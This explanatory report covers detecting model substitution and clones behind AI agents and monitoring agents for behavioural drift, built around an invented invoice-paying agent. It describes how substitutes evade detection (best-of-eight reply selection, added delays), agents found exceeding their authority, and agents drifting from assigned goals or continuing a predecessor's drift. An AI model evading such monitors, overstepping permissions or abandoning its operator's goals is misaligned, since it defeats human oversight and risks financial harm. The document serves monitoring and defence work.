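A genuine model's answers can also change during a long conversation. When asked for a random digit, an open Gemma model answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes an audit based on such random-number questions, which can also estimate the share of requests a seller has diverted. Tian's version of these questions, which compared answers with those from fresh conversations, wrongly flagged Gemma in every long session. The test by Gao and colleagues rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of attempts. Fang and colleagues' factual questions worked better. In Tian's reduced version, with the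 method's own decision rule, they wrongly flagged 3% of long sessions and caught 97% of substitutes.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, compares the suspect service with the genuine model on the same conversation. For each turn, the tester gets four replies from the official service and ranks the suspect reply among them by how typical it looks. If the suspect service is honest, each of the five ranks is equally likely. An honest reply therefore comes last one time in five, so the tester combines the results of several turns. On two closed models, four turns detected 81% of substitutes with 5.6% false alarms. The 16 extra calls cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The comparison replies must also be recent. In an earlier run with replies two to four days apart, the test flagged three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions.

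### Tracing a derived model to its owner

A developer may suspect that someone has fine-tuned their open model and sold it under a new name. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from traits a model already has, from watermarks, which a developer builds in. A planted ownership fingerprint counts as a watermark under this definition, despite its name.

A developer can mark a model by training it to answer a secret, meaningless phrase with a fixed reply, such as "harbour" in response to "violet ladder 77". If a suspect model gives the same reply, it very probably descends from the developer's model, because an unrelated model is unlikely to give it by chance. The test needs only the suspect model's outputs. However, further fine-tuning may weaken the planted habit, and someone selling a copy can filter out strange phrases or unusual replies. Planting many pairs of phrases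 and replies makes it more likely that at least one survives. Wang and colleagues describe AgentWM, a method for agents that show only their actions, which plants small preferences in the agent's choice and order of tool calls.

A dishonest claimant could try to fake such evidence with TRAP, an older method that *Say Shibboleth* covers. TRAP searches for a string of characters that makes an unmodified model likely to return a chosen answer. The claimant could then present that string as their secret phrase for a model they did not build. The real developer can guard against this by giving a third party a hash of the real phrases before releasing the model.

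Other methods work without planting anything in the model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) constructs prompts that make a base model consistently prefer one token to another, then checks whether the suspect model has the same preferences. In tests with five base models and about 700 suspects, this method outperformed TRAP and LLMmap. It can work from repeated outputs, but works better with token probabilities. General identification methods seem much weaker at tracing a derived model to its parent. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to find the parents of 22 derived models, it ranked the right parent first in only five cases.

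For the invoice agent, an ownership fingerprint would show at most that a clone runs on the provider's model. Anyone can rent that model, so this would not show that the clone came from the manufacturer.

### Why honest agents look alike and clones can pass

Suppose a supplier's agent and the invoice agent run on the same commercial model. They share its stylistic habits, tend to pick the same numbers when asked for random ones, and make the same mistakes about railway stations. A test that identifies the model gives the same result for both, although they belong to different companies.

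An agent's harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, can also leave traces. *Say Shibboleth* describes decoy services that collect separate evidence about an attacking agent's model and its harness. The harness evidence could help the bank distinguish the invoice agent from a thief's homemade script. Earlier work had identified which of 14 models was behind a web-browsing agent from the agent's actions and timing. *FLIPS* (2026) tries to identify individual instances, and notes that LLMmap was not designed or tested for that.

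An exact clone is harder to detect because it has the same model, instructions, tools and notes as the original. Given the same requests, the two are equally likely to give any particular reply, so no test of their replies can flag the clone more often than the original. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 1% of exact clones.

A clone becomes recognisable only as it starts to differ from the original agent. If the thief copied the notes on Monday, the clone won't know about a delivery dispute that the supplier reported on Wednesday. The supplier could ask about the dispute, though a thief who can still read the mailbox would know the answer.

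An inexact clone can still pass as the original agent. It picks up style from earlier messages, and its operator can generate several replies and send the most convincing one. In Tian's experiments with open models, choosing the best of eight replies by the tester's own measure cut detection from 90% to 78%. Choosing replies this way was much less effective at evading other measures, so testers should keep their measure private.

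### The ABCD framework

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines a registered model hash with a behavioural check. Its ABCD framework has four layers: algorithmic fingerprint, behaviour, cryptographic identity and delegation. The owner records a hash of the model's weights on a blockchain, along with the agent's decentralised identifier. Software then compares measurements such as response time and refusal rate with declared values.

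Their main theorem on model swaps concerns an attacker who replaces the registered weights. If at least one monitored measurement a then satisfies

|observed value of a − baseline of a| > τₐ,

where τₐ is the tolerance for that measurement, the check detects the swap. A corollary adds that the attacker escapes exactly when every measurement stays within its tolerance. The proof is short because the check raises an alarm, by definition, whenever a measurement exceeds its tolerance. Ramil and colleagues reply that the theorem is conditional and not circular, and that the open question is how many real swaps change a measurement enough. That is the question a user needs answered, and they ran no experiment on it.

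They illustrate the check with an invented trading agent that normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alarm but one of 230 does not. A slow network could trigger the same alarm with the right model in place, and an attacker with a faster model could avoid it by adding a delay.

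Two further theorems show that an attacker without the agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent, and that the blockchain wallet carries out only actions the owner has authorised. They rest on standard assumptions about signatures and blockchains, and they do not show which model is running.

The registered hash doesn't settle that either, because it identifies a file and the bank cannot see which file a remote server has loaded. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recheck the hash on a live agent, because its owner does not disclose the weights again. They leave out trusted hardware, whose attestation could connect the hash to the running program. They also accept that many agents may share one hash. A clone running the genuine model would therefore match both the hash and the expected behaviour, and only the key would distinguish it.

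### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a bank checks 100,000 agents and one in 1,000 is a clone. Its test detects 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of honest agents.

| | Clones | Honest agents | Share of flagged agents that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 100 | 99,900 | – |
| Flagged by one test | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Flagged by two tests that share half their false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |

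In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of clones among all agents, then

P(clone | alarm) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

Here, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 8.7%. The rest concern honest agents, because there are so many more of them.

A second test with the same error rates raises the figure to 90% if its errors are independent of the first test's. Independence here means that an honest agent that fails the first test is no more likely than any other honest agent to fail the second. However, requiring both alarms lets almost 10% of clones escape instead of 5%.

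Tian's results show that different tests may not err independently. A long conversation made genuine models fail several of them, so a second test of that kind would repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If it repeats half of them, as the last row of the table assumes, the second test adds little. The bank would do better to combine a fingerprint with a different kind of evidence, such as a repeated request number or a session that matches no registered instance.

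The 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. Researchers would need about 300 independent checks of honest agents with no alarms to show with 95% confidence that a test's rate is that low. If one session in 1,000 were substituted, only about 1.4% of alarms would be correct at LINEUP's measured rates. A test flags exact clones no more often than honest agents, so an alarm would leave the probability of such a clone at one in 1,000.

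An alarm is much more likely to be correct where cheating is common. Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 services in their field audit. If a quarter of all services really were false, and a test caught 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine services, about 97% of its alarms would be correct. Fingerprints are therefore better suited to auditing resellers than to searching for rare clones.

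### What a fingerprint can add to a key

A fingerprint gives some evidence about the model behind the agent's key, which the certificate only names. The two can work together if the manufacturer keeps records of the agent's inputs and outputs. Zhou proposes replaying a sample of them on the declared model and comparing the results. If a share ε of the replies came from something else and every such reply would fail, the chance of passing n random checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this chance to α gives the bound

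ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

At α = 5%, up to about 14% of replies could still come from another source after 20 passed checks, and up to about 3% after 100. But language models don't always give the same reply to the same prompt, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in repeatability among nine models. A less repeatable model needs a looser comparison, which a similar substitute can pass more easily.

A set of private factual questions like those of Fang and colleagues looks like the best starting point for the manufacturer, because it is cheap and needs only text. The manufacturer could record the agent's answers when it approves the agent and repeat the questions regularly. After an alarm, it should repeat the test in a fresh conversation, ask the provider whether the model has changed, and send payments to a clerk in the meantime. It should not revoke the agent's key on this evidence alone. The bank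 should never accept a familiar style in place of a valid signature.

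## Measuring whether an agent's behaviour has drifted

Saved answers to factual questions can show the manufacturer that its model has changed, but not whether the invoice agent still does its job the same way. Even with the same model, the agent might start paying invoices that it used to send to a clerk, for instance because its supplier notes have grown. To detect such a change, the manufacturer has to record how the approved agent behaves, keep measuring the same things, and decide in advance how large a difference should prompt an investigation.

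### Recording the baseline

The baseline should come from two sources, fixed tests and live work.

For the fixed tests, the manufacturer could collect 200 old invoices with known correct decisions, including 50 that don't match their orders. It would run a test copy of the agent on them, with no access to real payments. After each test, it would discard any notes the copy made, so that the copy can't remember the answers next time. The invoices never change, so they can't be the reason for a different result.

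The tools must also give the same replies. If someone has since corrected a purchase order, the agent may rightly decide differently. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every reply an agent receives from its tools and its model, and can play back some of them while the rest of the agent runs live. To test for drift, the manufacturer would play back the tools' replies and leave the model live. It should not play back everything. When Chawla and Koul planted faults in the code that guards an agent's tools, partial playback caught every fault that let a recorded unsafe action through, and full playback caught none. They used six recorded failures and simulated the model's replies, so their results provide little evidence of how much a real model varies.

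Live work includes kinds of invoice that nobody thought to put in the tests. But suppliers, prices and seasons also change, so live results may differ even if the agent has not changed.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends grouping test items by risk, running each item several times, and storing the results with the prompt and model versions. It also sets a separate limit for each group. For the invoice agent, the groups might be changed bank accounts, missing delivery records, amounts near €10,000 and ordinary invoices. With a single average, good results on hundreds of ordinary invoices could mask a rise in wrongly accepted bank accounts.

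### Choosing what to measure

| Measure | Cost | What it could reveal in the invoice agent | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call sequences | Low, if the program logs every call | It pays before it has looked up the delivery record | The right calls in the right order, with a wrong account number |
| Refusal and escalation rates | Very low | It sends twice as many invoices to clerks, or hardly any | The rate stays the same while the agent escalates the wrong invoices |
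| Task success | High for live work, since a person must check the decisions; low for fixed tests | It pays mismatched invoices | Correct results that it reached by breaking a rule |
| Permissions used | Low | It starts to use a permission that it never needed before | Harm within its usual permissions |
| Similarity of text embeddings | Moderate, with one extra model call per text | Its explanations to clerks change in tone or subject | Small changes of wording that matter |

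An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two payment instructions that differ in one digit of the account number have almost the same embedding, so embedding similarity is a poor measure for payments.

Checking whether an agent stays within its permissions complements checking whether it completes its task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents had exceeded their authority. A majority vote of three language models classified 97% of the first violations as steps that advanced the task. A monitor that checked only whether the agent finished its work might therefore have missed them.

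Any fixed list of measures can also miss a change that nobody expected. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A longer list covers more kinds of drift, but each extra measure adds false alarms unless the manufacturer makes all the tests less sensitive.

### Run-to-run variation and lasting change

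An agent's results can vary even when the agent hasn't changed. *ARIA* (2026), a study of an agent that tests car infotainment systems, ran each of six scenarios five times under identical conditions. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, and those with more than seven varied more. Most of the variation was in whether a run finished, and repeated runs that reached a verdict reached the same one. Earlier work cited in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that question-answering agents produced 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs.

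The manufacturer should therefore run each test perhaps ten times over several days, and record both the average and the spread of the results. A difference should count as drift only if it exceeds this spread and is still there at a later measurement.

Suppose the invoice agent escalated 4% of invoices in the baseline period and now escalates 8%. If the true rate is still p = 4%, the standard error of the rate in n cases is

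√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 500 cases the standard error is 0.88 percentage points, so the rise of four points is about 4.6 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. With 50 cases the standard error is 2.8 points, and the same rise is only about 1.4 standard errors. Here 8% means four escalations where the manufacturer expected two, and an unchanged agent would produce four or more about one time in seven.

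This calculation treats the 4% as exactly known. If the baseline also came from only 500 cases, its error would reduce the result from 4.6 to about 2.7 standard errors. With 5,000 baseline cases, the result would be about 4.2, so a long baseline period is worthwhile. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If one supplier sends thirty invoices with the same faulty order number, the agent may escalate all thirty for the same reason.

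### Comparing work that has the same goal

Even a statistically clear rise may come from a change in the work rather than in the agent. The invoice agent might escalate 2% of invoices from known suppliers and 22% of those from new ones. When new suppliers send 10% of the invoices, the overall escalation rate is 4%. When they send 30%, it is 8%, although the agent treats each kind of invoice as before.

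Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), at the bank Barclays, propose a remedy in *MI9*, their framework for supervising agents. They keep a separate baseline for each goal the agent pursues and compare its behaviour only with earlier work on the same goal. For the invoice agent, paying a known supplier and paying a new one would count as two goals. The escalation rate for each goal would be unchanged, so the monitor would raise no alarm.

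For events such as tool calls, MI9 measures the difference between the baseline frequencies P and the recent frequencies Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q).

The divergence is zero if the frequencies are identical, and at most log 2, or 0.693, if the two have no event in common. Suppose that in the baseline a third of the invoice agent's calls look up the order, a third look up the delivery record and a third make a payment. If the agent begins to skip half of the delivery checks, the shares become 40%, 20% and 40%. The divergence is then only 0.011, although the change is serious. In samples of 500 invoices, chance alone would give roughly 0.0004. The alarm threshold should therefore depend on how much the divergence normally varies, not on its maximum possible value.

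For quantities such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to rank higher or lower. When an agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour fits that goal. Otherwise a compromised agent could escape comparison by declaring a new goal. An alarm leads to closer monitoring or review by a person, but does not in itself count as a violation.

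Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and logs and also judged the results. The 99.81% detection rate is for the whole framework, including its permission checks and its rules about the order of actions, so it does not show how well the drift measure works. Comparing like with like is sound even without that evidence, and the manufacturer can do it with a spreadsheet.

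### The Agent Stability Index

A manager with many agents may prefer one number for each. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between expected and actual accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | How often the agent picks each tool; order of calls; values passed to the tools |
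| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement on joint decisions; messages needed to hand over a task; whether each agent keeps to its role |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new types of error; how often people intervene |

Rath scales each measure from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, and averages the measures within each group. The index is the weighted sum of these averages. The first 20 interactions form the baseline. Rath calculates the index over a moving window of 50 interactions, and an index below 0.75 for three windows in a row triggers an alarm.

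The paper's best-known result is that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath derived this number from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents. The simulation's settings defined what counted as correct, so the figure follows from its assumptions. It also refers to a fall below 0.85, not below the alarm level of 0.75. The manufacturer therefore can't conclude from it that trouble is likely after 73 invoices, or that the agent is safe before then.

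The index's weights can also hide a large change in a single measure. Each measure in the first group contributes at most 0.10 to the total, and the others contribute less. If people suddenly had to correct every one of the agent's decisions, the measure that tracks corrections could fall from 1 to 0, but an otherwise stable agent would still score 0.93. At least three measures would have to fall to 0 before the index dropped below 0.75. The coordination measures make up a quarter of the total but don't apply to an invoice agent that works alone.

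Twenty interactions are also too few for a baseline. An agent that escalates 4% of invoices has a 44% chance of escalating none of its first twenty. If that happens, its normal rate would later look like a change. Rath's list is a useful reminder of what can be measured, but the manufacturer should set separate alarms for the measures that matter for payments.

### A geometric measure and its failed test

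Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, tries to measure whether an agent keeps its character during a long session. He studied one agent, Ada, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and gets its character from a 4,200-token description that he calls the Card. The measurement takes four steps:

1. Ask the agent three fixed questions, 50 times each. One asks for a status update, for example, and another asks what persists between its sessions.
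2. For each question, record how often each opening of ten tokens occurs.
3. Calculate the distance d between each pair of questions as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their openings. The largest possible distance is √(log 2), or 0.833.
4. Convert each distance into a similarity, e⁻ᵈ, put the similarities in a table (a matrix), and add up all the entries of its inverse. The result is called the magnitude.

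The magnitude behaves like a count of distinct points. It is 1 if the three questions all get the same openings. If all three distances are equal, the formula reduces to

magnitude = 3 / (1 + 2e⁻ᵈ),

which gives 1.604 at the largest distance. Tanner expected a drifting agent to give increasingly similar openings to different questions, so that the triangle between the questions would shrink and the magnitude would fall.

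To test this, he filled the agent's context with office prose before asking the questions. The magnitude fell from 1.604 to 1.588 at about 143,000 tokens, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded the starting value, and it was 1.589 at about 259,000. But the filler was one block of text repeated. When he used varied text instead, he found no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. He now attributes the fall to the repetition and says the method's ability to diagnose drift is unconfirmed.

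A more basic weakness is that the magnitude could not distinguish Ada from the bare model. In the control experiment, Claude without the Card also scored 1.604, because its openings for the three questions didn't overlap either. An agent could replace all its answers and keep the same score, provided that its answers to different questions still differed from each other.

Tanner also compared answers to the same question with and without the Card, and those distances did vary, from 0.28 to 0.83. Comparing today's answers with saved answers to the same question would suit the manufacturer better and requires no geometry beyond step 3. Even that comparison measures only how the agent talks, which matters more for a personal assistant than for an agent that pays invoices.

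### Behavioural contracts

A behavioural contract is a written specification of what an agent must and must not do. A program checks the agent against it while the agent runs. Unlike a baseline, a contract does not require a record of the agent's past behaviour, so a rule such as "Never pay an account that is not on the approved list" can be checked from the first invoice.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) divides a contract into the conditions that must hold beforehand, the requests it covers, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for judging a run, and the limits on the agent's behaviour. The contract accepts a range of outcomes because an agent can solve a task in several ways. These include declining to answer and escalating to a person, so an agent does not fail for being careful.

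*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) adds steps for recovering from a breach. Its main theorem concerns an agent that drifts at a natural rate α and recovers at a higher rate γ, and bounds the expected drift at

D* = α/γ.

The formula is easiest to understand if each step adds α to the drift D and recovery removes a share γ of D. The two balance when γD = α, so with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.10, the drift would settle at 0.20. This result is useful only if someone can measure both rates for a real agent and the rates stay constant. The evaluation covered 200 scenarios and seven models in 1,980 sessions, and the software detected 5.2 to 6.8 breaches of "soft" rules per session. This is evidence that the software can find breaches of written rules, but weaker evidence that it can detect changes no rule covers.

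Contracts and baselines detect different problems. If the invoice agent escalates 8% of invoices instead of 4%, each escalation may be acceptable under its contract, so the change shows only in the rate. A single payment to an unapproved account breaks the contract but hardly affects any average. Both methods cover only observable actions, a limit that Otsuka and colleagues point out for contracts. An agent with a bad objective passes as long as it keeps to the rules.

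### A cumulative-sum chart by hand

At 50 invoices a day, the manufacturer would need ten working days to collect 500 cases for each comparison. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a factory quality-control method from 1954, can detect a moderate rise sooner by adding up small daily excesses.

At 4%, the manufacturer expects two escalations a day, and it wants to notice a rise to 8%, or four a day. It takes the midpoint, three, as its reference and calculates every evening

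new sum = max(0, old sum + today's escalations − 3).

It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 5. Suppose the agent changes after the third day.

| Day | Escalations in 50 invoices | Minus 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | +3 | 6, alarm |

No single day stands out. A common rule for daily counts raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, which here means seven or more escalations. If the true rate doubled, that rule would take about ten working days on average to raise an alarm, and the CUSUM would take about six. The CUSUM would also give fewer false alarms, roughly one every 500 working days compared with one every 280 for the daily rule.

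*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the threshold balances false alarms against delay in detecting drift. Raising it from 5 to 8 would make false alarms rarer but let a changed agent work unnoticed for several more days.

This chart detects only rises. For an agent that releases payments, a fall in escalations is more worrying, because the agent may be paying invoices that a clerk should see. A second chart can detect falls by adding 1 minus the day's escalations to a running sum. If escalations stopped, the sum would grow by one a day and exceed 5 on the sixth day.

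Alarm thresholds have to come from the agent's own baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules for drifting conversations on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with the first model and 1 of 18 with the second. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected 11 of 18 and 16 of 18, respectively, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. The manufacturer should therefore recalculate the thresholds after a model update.

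### Twenty false alarms a day

A large company might run 200 agents and test ten measures for each one daily, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per test. Even if no agent has changed, it should expect

200 × 10 × 0.01 = 20 false alarms a day.

Nobody will investigate twenty alarms every day for long, and a real one would probably go unnoticed among them.

The company can repeat each failed test on new cases and act only if the test fails again. This leaves about one false alarm every five days, or more if a faulty batch of invoices affects both tests, and delays any action by a day.

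Another option is to combine the ten measures into one test per agent, which leaves two false alarms a day. *AgentAssay* (2026) does this by turning each run into a list of numbers, including how often the agent used each tool. It then compares the average list μ_b of the baseline with the average list μ_c of the new version:

Δ² = (μ_b − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_b − μ_c).

Here Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary, and which of them vary together. A difference in a number counts for more if that number is usually steady, and two measures that always move together do not count twice. Hotelling's T² test, a standard method, then multiplies Δ² by a factor that depends on the number of runs and checks whether chance could explain the result. However, a change in one important measure can go unnoticed among nine unimportant ones, so the company should keep a separate alarm, or better still a contract,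 for anything that could cause a large loss.

Alarms should go to a person. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tested giving the warning to the model itself, using 20 risky prompts and six models, and found that behaviour improved only modestly and only in some respects. While someone investigates, the manufacturer can lower the invoice agent's limit from €10,000 to, say, €1,000 and send invoices above that to clerks.

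### Slow change and the fixed reference

A monitor can update its baseline by comparing each day's behaviour with that of the last few weeks. This avoids alarms about gradual, harmless changes, such as a growing number of foreign suppliers, but it can also miss harmful changes that happen gradually.

Suppose the manufacturer tests each day what share of mismatched invoices the agent would pay. The share is 2% in March and rises by 0.1 percentage points every working day. The monitor compares each day's share with the average of the previous 20 working days and raises an alarm if they differ by two points. The alarm never sounds, because the average stays only about one point behind. After 70 working days, in June, the agent would pay 9% of the mismatched invoices. A monitor that compared each day's share with the March figure would have raised the alarm after 20 working days.

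Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that a monitor with a moving baseline has a limited time to detect a sudden shift. If the baseline covers the last w measurements, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate w steps after the shift, because every value in the baseline then comes from the changed behaviour. A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if its reference moves. In their simulations of groups of communicating agents, a moving baseline caught an agent that turned harmful quickly but largely missed one that did so slowly. Fixed limits gave repeated false alarms as honest agents learned from a changing environment. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker.

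For the invoice agent, the manufacturer can run both charts. The moving baseline detects sudden changes without constant alarms about seasonal changes, and the fixed reference detects small changes that add up. When only the fixed chart raises an alarm, a person has to decide whether the agent or the business has changed. The fixed tests help with that decision because they use the same invoices as in March.

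### Approving a new baseline

An intended change, such as a new model version or new matching rules, makes the old baseline partly obsolete. Before release, the manufacturer should run the old and new versions on the same fixed tests and compare each risk group with its limit. If a group exceeds its limit, *Test Before You Deploy* suggests adapting the prompt or the workflow, or falling back on another option, then retesting. If the results are acceptable, the head of accounts payable approves them as the new reference, and the manufacturer stores them with the new version numbers. The live charts need new data and should start with cautious thresholds.

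The manufacturer should keep the old baselines, because small approved changes can add up. If each update may raise the share of mismatched invoices the agent pays by one percentage point, four updates in a year could raise it from 2% to 6%, even though someone approved each one. Comparing each new version with the first baseline as well as the latest one would reveal this.

A baseline can also be wrong from the start. Helm and colleagues warn that an attacker who is active during the reference period influences the standard for later behaviour. If the agent's notes already contain a false bank account when the manufacturer records the baseline, later payments to that account will look normal. Somebody should therefore check a sample of the baseline payments against the suppliers' own records before approving the baseline.

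## Finding out why an agent's behaviour changed

In June, the invoice agent sent 25 of its 1,050 invoices to clerks. At its baseline rate of 4% it would have sent about 42, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. Fewer problem invoices may have arrived that month, or the agent may have started to pay invoices that a clerk should see. In the second case, the manufacturer has to find out why the agent changed before it can fix the problem.

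| Possible cause | How it could reduce the number sent to clerks | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The new model treats an ambiguous delivery record as complete | The provider's announcements and the model name in the logs |
| Edited prompt or tool | Somebody told the agent to clear the backlog, or the delivery lookup now reports part deliveries as complete | The change records |
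| Long conversation | The agent copies its own earlier decisions in the same session | The length of the session at each payment |
| Accumulated memory | A note says that small differences are acceptable | Notes added since March |
| Different mix of work | Fewer new suppliers send invoices | The ordering system |
| Compromise | An attacker planted a note, edited the instructions or uses the agent's key | Payments at the bank that match no run in the agent's log |

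Compromise overlaps with the other causes because an attacker usually has to change one of the agent's parts. However, a thief with the agent's key can make payments from another computer without changing any of them. If the bank lists a payment that is missing from the agent's log, the manufacturer should suspend the key at once, before investigating. Otherwise, tests can show which part changed, and the change records may show who changed it.

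### Tests that separate the causes

The manufacturer can run a test copy of the agent ten times on each of the 50 mismatched invoices from its fixed tests. The tools should read the records as they stood in March, but with today's tool software, since replies recorded in March would hide a changed tool. Each run then restores one more part:

1. Today's agent continues a copy of its current session.
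2. The agent starts a fresh session.
3. The manufacturer also turns the notes off.
4. It also restores the instructions and tools from March.
5. It also switches to the model version from March.

Two more runs help to interpret these. One restores the March instructions but keeps today's notes. The other gives today's agent last month's real invoices, with the records as they stood in May, when the agent sent 4% of invoices to clerks.

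The table shows invented results for five situations. In every row except the last, the figures are the share of mismatched invoices that the agent pays. In March, that share was 2% with or without notes.

| Run | Long session | Accumulated notes | Model update | Fewer problem invoices | Edited instructions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current session | 40% | 40% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| 2. Fresh session | 2% | 40% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
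| 3. Notes off as well | 2% | 2% | 40% | 2% | 25% |
| 4. March instructions and tools as well | 2% | 2% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 5. March model as well | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fresh session, March instructions, today's notes | 2% | 40% | 40% | 2% | 17% |
| Share of May's invoices sent to clerks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4% | 2.4% |

A large fall from one numbered run to the next suggests that the part the manufacturer restored between them caused the change. If an edited instruction were the only cause, the fall would come in run 4. If the agent passes all five runs and also treats May's invoices as it did in May, the work has changed rather than the agent. If it passes all five runs but sends fewer of May's invoices to clerks than it did in May, the agent has changed in a way the fixed tests don't cover.

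The behaviour in the last column has two causes. Suppose a manager told the agent in early June to clear the backlog quickly, and the agent then saved notes saying that small differences are fine. Clearing only the notes lowers the share of mismatched invoices the agent pays to 25%, and restoring only the instructions lowers it to 17%, so neither fix is enough by itself.

Sometimes two changes have an effect only together. Undoing either one removes the effect, so a manufacturer that undoes them one at a time will blame whichever it undoes first. To check, the manufacturer can make only the suspected change to the approved agent. If the agent still pays 2%, that change was not enough on its own.

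Run 5 is possible only while the provider still offers the March version. After that, the manufacturer has to reason by elimination. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, points out that model services keep no state between calls, so an agent with its original prompt and an empty memory sends exactly the same input as before. If its replies have changed by more than the usual variation, the cause must be on the provider's side. The saved factual questions provide a second check.

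### Model updates

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that ran the output directly would have failed. An update can therefore break a customer's system even if the model is no less capable. The researchers could identify the cause because OpenAI still offered both dated versions.

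### Long sessions and copied behaviour

Goal drift is a departure from the goal in an agent's instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with an agent that managed a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising emissions, while the agent received emails and news articles meant to push it towards the opposite goal. In some runs, it had to pursue the opposite goal for a while before switching back. They tested four models, with 20 random seeds per setting. All four drifted to some extent, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

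Arike and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the cause. When they replaced the earlier conversation with a meaningless message of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less, so length alone does not explain the drift. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

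In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and ten seeds. GPT-4o mini drifted under the same kind of pressure, but the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal before, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

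These models have successors by now, so their ranking matters less than the finding that a model may keep to its goal in an ordinary test but still continue another agent's mistakes. For example, a new model that takes over the invoice agent's half-finished month-end session might go on approving mismatched invoices because its predecessor did. The manufacturer would then wrongly blame the new model, unless it also tested the new model in a fresh session. However, the effect seems to depend heavily on the task, since it varied between the trading simulation and a simulated emergency room.

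Editing the instructions during a session may not work either. After 15 steps, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. The manufacturer should therefore start a new session after every edit.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that departures from the user's instructions levelled off in long conversations instead of growing without limit, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which they settled. Repeating the matching rules every twenty invoices would be a simple precaution. Run 1 has to continue a real session because repetitive filler can produce false signs of drift, as it did in Tanner's experiment.

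In the same trading experiments, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how well agents kept to their goals. Arike and colleagues added sentences telling the agent that this was its "one and only" goal and that it should ignore the other, and drift fell significantly in every comparison. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini kept perfectly to its goal only when they stated explicitly in the prompt that the budget included shares it already held. The manufacturer should therefore not assume that a small edit is harmless when it compares two versions of its instructions.

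### Changes of character inside the model

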